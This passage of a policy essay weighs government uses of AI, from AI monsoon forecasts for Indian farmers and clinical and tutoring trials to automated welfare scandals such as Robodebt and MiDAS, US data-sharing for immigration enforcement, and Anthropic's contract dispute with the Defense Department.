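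An accurate forecast helps only if farmers act on it. The best evidence that they do comes from an earlier trial of a different forecast, issued more than a month ahead, in the Indian state of Telangana. In that trial, reported in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive the forecast, insurance or neither. Farmers' own predictions were unreliable, with optimists expecting the monsoon about two and a half weeks earlier than pessimists, sometimes in the same village.

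About a third of farmers got bad news from the forecast. They planted 22 percent less land than similar farmers without it, and many turned to other business. Their net savings rose by about $560. Another third learned that the season would be longer than they had feared, so they planted 15 percent more land and spent a third more on inputs. They harvested more, but their profits did not clearly rise. Multiplying $560 by the number of farmers who receive a forecast would therefore be wrong. Still, the trial fits Hayek's argument well, because the same message led some people to expand their farms and others to open a shop, and the forecasters didn't have to know which choice would suit each person.

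Researchers have less evidence about the 38 million farmers who received the AI forecast. Precision Development's registry entry, *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, describes an experiment in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 randomly chosen blocks (subdivisions of a district) got voice calls and texts, while farmers in 61 other blocks got only texts. Because both groups received the forecast, the experiment can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast itself. The researchers moved the trial's end date from December 2025 to June 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials.

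AI support for clinicians has been tested more carefully, with less encouraging results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health, a private company. Half of the 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, had a language model that read their notes during the consultation and warned of possible mistakes. They could ignore its warnings.

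Officers with the AI wrote better notes and more suitable treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly recover better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. At $0.04 per patient, treating 1,000 patients with the AI's help would add $40, a bargain if it prevented five failures, but it may have prevented none. Patients whose officers had the AI also spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, which more than covers the cost of running the model but not the cost of building the system or training staff.

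Leaving the decision to the person on the spot, as Hayek recommended, may have weakened the effect. In a sample of 1,000 serious warnings, experts rated 92 percent of the AI's advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in only 20 percent of cases, and the experts thought most of their responses to it were unjustified. Models have improved since mid-2025, but a better model won't help a patient whose clinician ignores its advice.

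AI tutors have done well in trials too. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi tested one with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Pupils who had worked with the AI solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent of those who had worked with human tutors alone. The companies that made the product ran the trial. A human tutor also checked every message the AI drafted, so the trial doesn't show what a cheaper, unsupervised tutor would achieve. *StudentBench* (2026) let AI tutors plan and teach lessons by themselves for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, and found gains equivalent to those from human tutoring, but people preparing for that exam are probably more motivated than the average 14-year-old. Evidence for school science under ordinary conditions is still fairly sparse, according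 to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026).

Neither the clinics nor the tutors were government programmes, so these trials show what a government could buy. A tutor counts as a decentralised use only if pupils choose what to do with it. If a ministry sets the lessons, the tutor is an ordinary public service delivered by software.

### Are the forecasts worth the money?

According to the Innovation Commission, the monsoon forecasts cost about $0.027 per farmer in 2025, including producing the forecasts and testing and sending the messages. That comes to roughly $1 million for 38 million farmers. Four randomised trials of weather forecasts or advice found average gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. The table starts from the lowest gain and adds two deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

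| Step | Amount per farmer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in a trial | $5.00 | Lowest of the four published results |
| Gain in the national programme | $0.50 | Assumes one recipient in ten gains as much as the average trial farmer, and the rest gain nothing |
| Loss from wrong forecasts | $0.20 | Assumes one recipient in fifty loses $10 |
| Net gain | $0.30 | $0.50 minus $0.20 |
| Cost | $0.027 | Published estimate |
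| Net gain per dollar spent | about $11 | $0.30 divided by $0.027 |

The calculation covers one season. It leaves out what Google and others spent developing the weather models, as well as any benefit from farmers passing the forecast to neighbours. It also assumes that crop prices stay the same. If millions of farmers harvested more, prices might fall, and some of the benefit would go to people who buy food.

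The University of Chicago reports that the economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs its initiative behind the forecast, estimates a return of more than $100 per dollar. That requires an average net gain of $2.70 per farmer, which is possible but would need far more farmers to benefit than the table assumes. The published costs and trial results also come from a group based at a research centre that Kremer directs. In *Artificial intelligence could dramatically improve weather forecasting*, Ritchie finds Kremer's estimate believable but warns that such figures are hard to verify with so few trials.

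India's low cost may be hard to repeat elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announces $60 million to help governments reach 100 million farmers over three years. Even if every farmer received forecasts in all three years, that would be $0.20 per farmer per year, about seven times India's figure, before counting what the governments spend. The money also pays for crop-disease forecasts and other work. With the table's pessimistic net gain of $0.30, the benefits would exceed the cost by only 50%.

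To judge bias, we need to know what an extra dollar would achieve, and forecasts may do best on this measure. Once a forecast exists, texting it to another Indian farmer costs less than half a cent. The national government has phone numbers for over 100 million farmers, so it could have texted the remaining 62 million or so for about $300,000. Some of them may gain less than the first 38 million because they irrigate their fields or live where the models are less accurate.

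### The same calculation for surveillance

Police forces seldom publish the figures needed for a comparable calculation about a surveillance system, so the numbers below are invented. They describe a hypothetical city that spends $1 million a year on face recognition.

| Effect in one year | Invented value | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 crimes prevented, at $10,000 each | +$2,000,000 | Install the system first in randomly chosen districts, and survey residents there and nearby about crime |
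| 500 wrongful stops, at $500 each | −$250,000 | Record every alert, what officers did and whether the match was right |
| 100,000 people who each avoid a meeting or protest, at $10 each | −$1,000,000 | Compare attendance at lawful events, petitions and complaints in the same districts |
| Net benefit | +$750,000 | |

The city gets back only $0.75 per dollar spent, so the system isn't worth buying. If we ignored deterred speech, the return would be $1.75 and the system would look worth buying. It would also be worth buying if missing a meeting cost each person $1 instead of $10. The result depends on deterred speech, which is the hardest effect to measure and the one a police department has least reason to study.

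The number of arrests is a poor measure of how much crime the cameras prevent. Police might have caught the same people without them. Thieves may also move a few streets away and keep stealing, so the survey has to include nearby districts.

Wrongful stops can be common even when the software rarely makes a mistake. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are wanted. If the software recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other people, it produces nine correct alerts and ten false ones a day, or about 3,650 false alerts a year. The table's figure of 500 wrongful stops is therefore right only if officers dismiss most false alerts after checking the photograph. If officers trusted the software more, the same system would do several times as much harm.

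The success of monsoon forecasts can't establish that governments buy too much control, because there are no real figures for surveillance to compare it with. The forecasts do show that a government can pass over something valuable for reasons other than a shortage of money. A country of India's size can fund a programme costing $1 million without cancelling any cameras. If control displaces uses like this one, it is more likely to do so by taking up officials' time or changing what leaders need from farmers than by using up money, as Xu's findings on Chinese public spending suggest.

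### Why governments pass them over

Until recently, cost was a good reason to neglect local forecasts. Traditional weather models can require hundreds of millions of dollars in infrastructure, while some AI models run on a desktop computer. Masiwal and colleagues note that next-day forecasts in some low-income countries have been worse than week-ahead forecasts in rich ones. After good AI models became freely available, governments moved quickly. Precision Development sent forecasts to 9.45 million Indian farmers in 2024, and the ministry's programme reached four times as many a year later. If officials had mainly disliked giving farmers information the state couldn't control, cheaper forecasts would have made little difference.

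But the programme needed outsiders to get it going. Researchers in Chicago led the comparison of models, and part of the money came from a fund backed by the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates. One likely reason outsiders were needed is that no single agency had everything the programme required. The weather service had the rainfall records, while the agriculture ministry had the phone numbers. A police force, by contrast, often has the cameras, the photographs and the officers who act on a match. Later events give this explanation some support, since agencies were willing to take on the job once they had seen a partnership work. Mukherjee's (2026) *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* reports that the weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes a model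 from three Indian government institutes that supports farmers in 16 states.

Scattered beneficiaries are a less convincing explanation, at least in India. A farmer who might gain fifty cents from a forecast won't travel to Delhi to lobby for it, while a camera company has good reason to send a salesman. But farmers are a large part of the electorate, and by the earlier crop-forecast arithmetic, a leader who needs many votes should pay for forecasts even without lobbying. The explanation may work better where farmers can't vote their rulers out.

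Governments may pass over these uses because officials get too little credit for them. One farmer quoted by the University of Chicago said he would rely in future on "the information shared by scientists", which credits scientists rather than the government, but this is a single remark in the programme's own publicity. Odisha's experiment offers a better test because it assigned the calls at random. If a survey found that farmers in the 57 blocks that got calls think no better of the state government than farmers in the other 61, politicians would have little reason to pay for the calls. A similar survey after a camera installation would show whether surveillance wins more gratitude.

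Private supply explains some gaps better than others. Companies have little reason to sell forecasts to small farmers, because one buyer can tell the whole village. That is a strong argument for public provision, so governments can't easily justify neglecting forecasts by pointing to the market. But companies can charge each user for AI tutors and general assistants, and many people in rich countries already have these tools. The OECD's members may therefore have few decentralised uses partly because their citizens don't need the state to provide them. This explanation is much weaker for poor countries. Less than 1 percent of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, and 2.2 billion people are offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

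Weak evidence is another legitimate reason for caution. The Kenyan trial found no clear benefit to patients. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, farmers who received weather and market texts didn't change their behaviour, possibly because they were getting up to a hundred messages a month. Advice can also fail because the user can't afford to follow it. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) describes a Kenyan farmer who learns from an app that armyworms are eating her maize but still has to pay for the remedy. Yet if weak evidence were the main obstacle, it should hold back surveillance as well. If a government demands randomised trials of crop advice but buys cameras after a sales demonstration, that double standard would be better evidence of bias than any count of systems.

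The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) lists gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions as obstacles to AI in developing countries. These gaps can hinder some uses more than others. A government can install cameras in a few city districts with reliable electricity, while a farming app needs a signal wherever there are farms. Poor infrastructure can therefore lead governments to favour control systems in their purchases even if officials have no preference for control. This effect should be smaller for tools that work over text message or radio, so poor infrastructure is a weaker excuse for neglecting them.

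### When state records help people act for themselves

Many of the farmers who received the monsoon forecast were on the register of PM-Kisan, a national scheme that pays farmers who own land. Odisha has its own register for Krushi Samruddhi, a free service that gives farming advice by phone. Greater legibility made this decentralised use cheaper, and the annual cost per farmer fell from $0.76 to less than $0.20 as the service grew from 1.4 million to 5 million farmers. The service raised average profits by $4.50 to $13 per farmer.

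Officials who keep a list of landowners' phone numbers to send forecasts could also use it to chase a tax debt or find the organisers of a farmers' protest. The forecasts are a good reason to keep the list, but they don't prevent these other uses. The arrangement would be safer if the forecasting programme received only phone numbers and districts, since it doesn't need to know who owns which field.

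Because PM-Kisan pays landholders, a register based on it can also miss tenants and labourers, as the land registers Scott describes missed people with grazing rights. Some of the tenants and labourers it misses will hear the forecast from others, as farmers did in a trial in Pakistan. Radio could reach more of them without a register, although it can't tailor forecasts to individual farmers.

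## Recognising an automated scheme that repeats old planning failures

A tenant farmer left off a register may not receive a weather forecast, but when a welfare office misreads its records, someone can lose her income or spend years repaying money she never owed. Automated schemes in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan did this to several hundred thousand people, and two of the three used no machine learning.

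### Robodebt's average fortnight

Australia pays many benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the welfare office, while employers reported each person's pay to the tax office, often as a single figure for the year. From 2015 the Robodebt scheme compared the two records by computer. If they didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income.

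Suppose someone earns 26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and earns nothing in the second half. She claims benefits only in the second half and correctly reports zero income, so she owes nothing. But averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives her an income of 1,000 in each one. Say the benefit is 500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. An income of 1,000 would entitle her to only 50, so the government seems to have overpaid her by 450 in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 in total. The 10 percent penalty that Robodebt could add brings the bill to 6,435.

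Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and its errors don't cancel out. People claim benefits when they earn least, so averaging tends to move income from fortnights when they were working to fortnights when they needed help. Students are especially exposed to these errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an article in The Conversation.

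The welfare office had compared its records with the tax office's for years without causing a scandal. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a reprint of the public inquiry's overview, describes the older method. Officials picked about 20,000 files a year that looked most likely to contain an overpayment, asked the recipient about the mismatch and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt set out to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, with as little staff time as possible. Recipients therefore had to investigate the mismatches themselves. The scheme went back about five years, although the office's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

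Only about 40 percent of people made contact during the pilots, so officials could have predicted that the system would average most people's earnings. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online stage, had debts based on averaging. Some of them may have owed money, so the 76 percent is not an error rate. The government later cancelled all debts that relied on averaging, and no reliable figure exists for how many were for the wrong amount as well as unlawful.

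*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, though Eureka Street gives a higher count of 526,000. According to a timeline in The Conversation, the government agreed in a 2020 settlement to repay A$751 million it had collected unlawfully, plus A$112 million in interest. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, about A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want an individual assessment will start receiving payments in mid-2028, more than a decade after the first debts.

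The government had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Eureka Street reports that the scheme instead cost A$565 million, and The New Daily (2026) puts the cost at more than A$2.4 billion after the class actions. The larger figure probably includes the cancelled debts, because those debts, the interest and the whole 2026 settlement add up to about A$2.39 billion. Cancelling a debt that nobody owed isn't a real loss to the taxpayer, so a better estimate is roughly A$1.1 billion, which is the lower figure plus the 2026 settlement.

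In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It cleared four other people of corruption. The ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. When his office raised doubts again in 2018, officials dismissed them.

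By then newspapers had been reporting false debts for more than a year, and tribunals had ruled against averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that aspects of averaging broke social security law. The government soon stopped relying on it, nearly five years after the first legal warning.

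### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's unemployment agency also averaged people's wages, but it then accused them of fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went into use in October 2013. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, employers reported wages by the quarter, and if an employer didn't say which weeks the wages were for, MiDAS spread them evenly over all 13. One woman's notice stated that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week of a quarter. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and added a penalty of four times that, $18,824. She later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case isn't a proven mistake, but the agency had based its finding on an average instead of a record of her weekly earnings.

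An overpayment is fraud only if the claimant misled the agency on purpose. To establish intent, MiDAS sent people a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. MiDAS treated anyone who didn't reply within 10 or 14 days as guilty by default, along with anyone who chose the answer "I needed the money", even if they had denied any intention to deceive. The system reviewed claims up to six years old, so many questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer had reason to check. The emails announcing the questionnaires didn't mention fraud. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

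In a separate ruling, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, the court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed decision trees that the agency had written. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each of the computer's recommendations, which the agency did not consistently do. But the same firm also wanted to "reverse" a culture in which staff thought fraud findings were too punitive.

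The 93 percent error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS comes from a partial check of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports. After a fuller review, officials reversed about 70 percent of fraud findings, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved.

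The 70 percent reversal rate is strong evidence that MiDAS could not detect fraud, but much weaker evidence about how often it miscalculated benefits. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, whatever the person had done.

The number of victims is uncertain too. The court mentions 67,740 individuals, but that is probably a count of cases, since the agency counted 67,739 cases, including appealed ones. The agency puts the number of people accused at 49,910. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, estimates that about 40,000 of the accusations were false.

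A fund that received the penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after MiDAS began and four months after claimants sued. It later refunded more than $20.8 million. In 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,200 people, according to Bridge Michigan. By then, some of them had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

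### A missing receipt in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare scandal involved machine learning, but an ordinary legal rule caused much of the harm. The tax office paid parents an advance allowance that covered most of their childcare costs, and parents paid the rest. If childcare cost €10,000, the allowance was €9,000 and a parent could prove paying only €900 of her €1,000 share, the office could demand the whole €9,000 back. It treated some parents as deliberate cheats and refused them an affordable repayment plan, so a €100 shortfall could leave a parent in debt for years.

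From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose whom to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it scored applications for the risk of error and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who wasn't told why the model had picked them. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Other families came under suspicion through group investigations of childcare agencies, which didn't depend on the model. A better model would therefore have spared some parents a check, but it would not have helped those who were checked and had lost a receipt.

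The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Minimum compensation of €30,000 each totals at least €1.2 billion, not counting cancelled debts and larger individual claims. A meaningful error rate cannot be calculated, because the office took everything back from people who had made small mistakes as well as from people who had cheated.

An internal lawyer advised the office in March 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly, and the national ombudsman publicly criticised it that August. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, still upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges in its report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the cabinet resigned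 a month later.

### Why courts and newspapers took so long

Scott's four conditions seem to belong to dictatorships, but all three schemes met versions of them.

| Condition | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified records | One average for up to 26 fortnights | One missing payment as grounds to reject a whole year | One average for 13 weeks, and silence as proof of intent |
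| Confidence in a central plan | Full launch without a proper evaluation of the pilot | A strict rule that ignored hardship | Fraud findings by computer, usually at night |
| Power to use force | Cuts to current benefits, tax refunds and debt collectors | Recovery of several years' allowances | Seizure of tax refunds and wages |
| Weak resistance | Scattered tribunal cases and misled overseers | A top court that sided with the office | Notices that many people never saw |

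The second condition fits worst. Officials in Canberra and Lansing wanted to save money, not to build a new society, and Michigan's agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The budget was a better clue than the utopian plan that Scott's theory would have led us to look for.

Even in a democracy such as Australia, a welfare office can often take money from someone first and leave them to appeal, whereas police generally have to convince a court before the state can punish anyone.

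Claimants had trouble using the courts and newspapers, though neither was weak in general. Fighting a debt of 2,000 may cost more than paying it. When an Australian recipient won at a tribunal, the office could drop that one debt and keep averaging everybody else's income. In the Netherlands, parents reached the highest court but lost. Overseers depended on information from the officials they were overseeing. Press coverage didn't help much while ministers thought that being tough on benefit claimants was popular. In January 2015, Australia's social services minister promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

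Democracy still made a difference, as legal challenges and public pressure helped stop all three schemes, and the governments paid people back. Public inquiries produced most of the evidence above. A similar scheme in a country without such inquiries might never become known, so famous failures will tend to make democracies look worse than they are.

These cases lend some support to the claim that governments seek more control than its benefits justify. Robodebt ran for years although it lost money and harmed people. But its promoters expected it to make money, so it is better evidence of bad forecasting, and of officials hiding bad news, than of a wish to control people for its own sake.

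### Newer schemes and better ones

Choosing only scandals would repeat the mistake Scott's critics accuse him of. Australia's checks before Robodebt are a useful comparison because they used the same kind of data in the same office. According to the inquiry's overview, those 20,000 reviews a year had probably already found most of the overpaid money. Robodebt's designers dropped the conversation with the recipient and the employer, which had made the matching safe, to pursue the much less promising files that remained.

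Michigan's fraud checks have also failed by letting fraud through. Between March 2020 and September 2021, the state paid up to $8.5 billion in probably fraudulent unemployment claims and avoided paying an estimated $43.7 billion more, Michigan Public (2021) reports. On those figures, the agency stopped about 84 percent of the fraud by value. The estimate of money not paid is necessarily rough, and it doesn't show how many honest people waited for their benefits. Still, welfare offices have reason to keep looking for fraud despite the failure of MiDAS.

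A British scheme repeated Robodebt's mistake in 2025. The tax office stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that a parent had left the country and not returned. Some had come home by a route that the records missed, and others had never boarded the flight they had booked. Ministers had announced savings of £350 million over five years based on a small pilot. In the pilot, officials had also checked payroll records to see whether the parent was still working in Britain, but they dropped that check in the full scheme. After The Detail and the Guardian reported on the families that autumn, the tax office apologised, restored the check and began reviewing the cases. The scheme used simple data matching, not machine learning, and the correction took months rather than years.

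Amsterdam went further and tested a machine-learning model, Smart Check, before relying on it to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw reported in 2025 that although the developers left out nationality, they found in testing that the model still wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often. They adjusted the training data to correct this, but in a live trial in 2023 the model was biased against Dutch citizens and women instead. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding real problems, and the city cancelled it.

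Although Amsterdam spent years on Smart Check and never adopted it, the project was a success as public administration because the city had decided beforehand what to measure and was willing to act on a bad result. Its officials were also free to stop, because the budget didn't already depend on money the model was expected to recover.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor should first ask what happens to someone who never opens the office's letter. If that person is given a debt or a fraud finding, the office has reversed the burden of proof. A pilot can show how much harm this would do. Suppose the office writes to 1,000 people, 400 reply, and half of those turn out to owe nothing. If the other 600 are similar, the office would wrongly charge 300 people by issuing debts automatically. They may not be similar, so the office should track down a random sample of them before it charges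 anyone who didn't reply.

Another warning sign is that savings enter the budget before the pilot results are in. Managers who then find a fault must explain a budget shortfall as well as fix the system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such savings and show them to the finance department. Robodebt's expected savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews implied an average of about A$1,270 per review. An auditor could have tested that average cheaply by having staff investigate a few hundred mismatches chosen at random, rather than from the most suspicious files.

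Many agencies will say that a human makes the final decision. Michigan's 44 percent reversal rate for cases with an investigator shows why that isn't enough, since staff could be working through the same decision trees as the computer. Useful questions are how often staff disagree with the system, whether they need a manager's permission to do so, and how long they have for each case. If 20 officers reject three of the system's 10,000 findings in a year, either the system is almost perfect or the officers aren't really checking it. An auditor can find out which by adding some cases of people already known to be innocent.

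Appeal results are easy to misread. In Michigan, judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). An agency that ignores such results, or settles each case without asking what went wrong, can repeat the same error thousands of times. The royal commission recommended publishing important tribunal decisions and sending them to senior officials.

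But few people appeal. Only 4,955 of Michigan's 67,739 cases were resolved on appeal, so an agency that counted only successful appeals as errors would have reported an error rate of at most 7 percent. When officials reviewed the cases nobody had appealed, they reversed 70 percent. An auditor should therefore draw a random sample from all findings, including debts that people paid without complaint, and have someone who can't see the computer's result investigate each one from the beginning.

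## Checking whether systems are turned to new purposes: the United States

A system can pass an audit like this and later be used for a purpose nobody proposed when the government bought it. Officials can send its records to another agency, use the same software on different people, or renegotiate a contract to remove the limits on its use. US officials did or attempted all three in 2025 and 2026, and someone reading the original purchase records would have seen little sign of it.

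### Tax and benefit records

US law makes tax returns confidential, including those of people who are in the country illegally but still owe tax. One exception lets the IRS give information to agencies investigating crimes unrelated to tax. In March 2025 an executive order told agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records, with the stated aim of finding waste, fraud and abuse. In April the Treasury and Homeland Security signed an agreement to use the tax exception for immigration enforcement. It can be a crime to stay in the country after a final deportation order, so ICE could ask for the addresses of people it said it was investigating for this.

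ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS handed over about 47,000. In November Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, halted the sharing. The law requires an agency to include the taxpayer's address in its request, and ICE had often failed to supply a proper one. This requirement stops an agency from using tax records to locate people it can't find. In February 2026 the judge found that about 42,700 of the disclosures, or roughly nine in ten, were unlawful.

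In the same month, a judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE not to use the addresses, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement itself, finding that its challengers were unlikely to win. The appeals court was reviewing the agreement as written, whereas Kollar-Kotelly had ruled on what the agencies did under it.

In the summer of 2025 health officials also gave ICE access to enrolment data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which covers nearly 80 million people. A California judge blocked this in the states that had sued, but in December he allowed the government to share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, though not medical records. The Agriculture Department demanded the names and Social Security numbers of people receiving food aid, and another judge blocked that demand in the states that challenged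 it. Most of these orders were preliminary, so rulings after February 2026 may have changed the position.

Immigration policy explains most of this without assuming a general wish to control the population. The president won the election after promising mass deportations, and officials need to know where people live to deport them. The executive order's stated reason, stopping fraud, fits less well. An agency looking for wrongly paid benefits would send the records to auditors, who could stop the payments, and would have little reason to send addresses to deportation officers.

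The tax agreement also tests whether the government puts revenue first. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, estimated that undocumented immigrants paid $59.4 billion in federal taxes in 2022. Employers withhold much of that from wages, so it wouldn't all disappear if people became afraid to file, but losing even 5 percent would cost about $3 billion a year. A government that cared mainly about revenue would protect the promise of secrecy, and this one risked it for immigration enforcement. Because officials were choosing between two goals, their decision is better evidence of priorities than a count of systems. It also fits the selectorate argument that democracies have weak reasons to protect people who can't vote.

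### Face matching on the street

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. ICE and Customs and Border Protection have used it since May 2025, according to FedScoop. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app, reported that its face matching relies on a system the government normally uses when people enter or leave the country. Travellers expect a passport check at an airport, but the app lets officers use the same kind of matching on someone walking down a street who hasn't asked to cross a border.

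Both agencies label the app high-impact. Officers had been using it for eight months when Homeland Security published its inventory in January 2026, but ICE still hadn't finished assessing the app's effects or set up monitoring for privacy violations. ICE also had no fail-safe against serious harm and no way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April to put the required safeguards in place or stop using such systems.

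A security explanation is also plausible here. Officers sometimes need to identify a person who has no papers or gives a false name, and a quick match could spare someone with legal status a trip to a detention centre. If that were the main use, officers would scan people they already had a specific reason to stop, and they would let many of them go after the scan. If they were using the app to find targets, they would scan many people without such a reason. The department could settle the question by publishing the number of scans, the reason for each stop and what happened next.

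ICE added 25 AI uses to its list between the summer of 2025 and January 2026. One sorts tips from the public, and another reviews data from mobile phones. Not all of the additions are for enforcement, since one scores job applicants' CVs.

### Buying data on a million people

Agencies can also get around limits on government records by buying data from companies. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a $125 million deal for a service that can monitor a million people. ICE wants the service to identify "potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize". When ICE researched the market in 2025, it listed data including court records, social media posts, property records, international travel and people's locations.

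The idea is older than the current administration. The defence company CACI ran a similar service from September 2020 to March 2025, according to contract documents that the campaign group Democracy Forward obtained through a records request. The service also had to be able to monitor a million people, and ICE wanted to share the results with partners, including some abroad. The government committed about $106 million to it, or about $24 per person per year if it ran at full capacity, which is far less than an officer would cost.

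The CACI contract began under Donald Trump, ran throughout Joe Biden's presidency, and ended after Trump returned, so one president's wish for control can't explain the whole programme. An agency with a permanent duty to investigate smuggling and fraud would want such a service under any president. But a system that one government buys for smuggling cases is available to the next government for whatever it considers a threat. Democracy Forward's Daniel McGrath told Wilkinson that the administration is now using such systems to intimidate immigrants and silence protesters. The contracts can't confirm that, because they show what the system must be able to do but not whose names are on the list. Homeland Security would not discuss its safeguards with Wilkinson.

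Vendors may also have had some influence. More than 50 companies responded to ICE's first inquiry. The agency then changed its requirements and announced that it would buy from Thomson Reuters without competition. It reversed that decision after the industry complained, and received one offer. An agency that depends on one company's data has a reason to keep renewing the contract, even if it would choose something else after a fresh evaluation.

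### Anthropic's two limits

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, tried to widen its uses of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms, which allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

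In autumn 2025, while planning a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke a law to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

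Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, so his refusal was not a general objection to military work. Fortune (2026) reports that the company complained that the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses.

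The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company had to challenge the designations in separate courts, because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the appeals court in Washington.

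### Two courts and two laws

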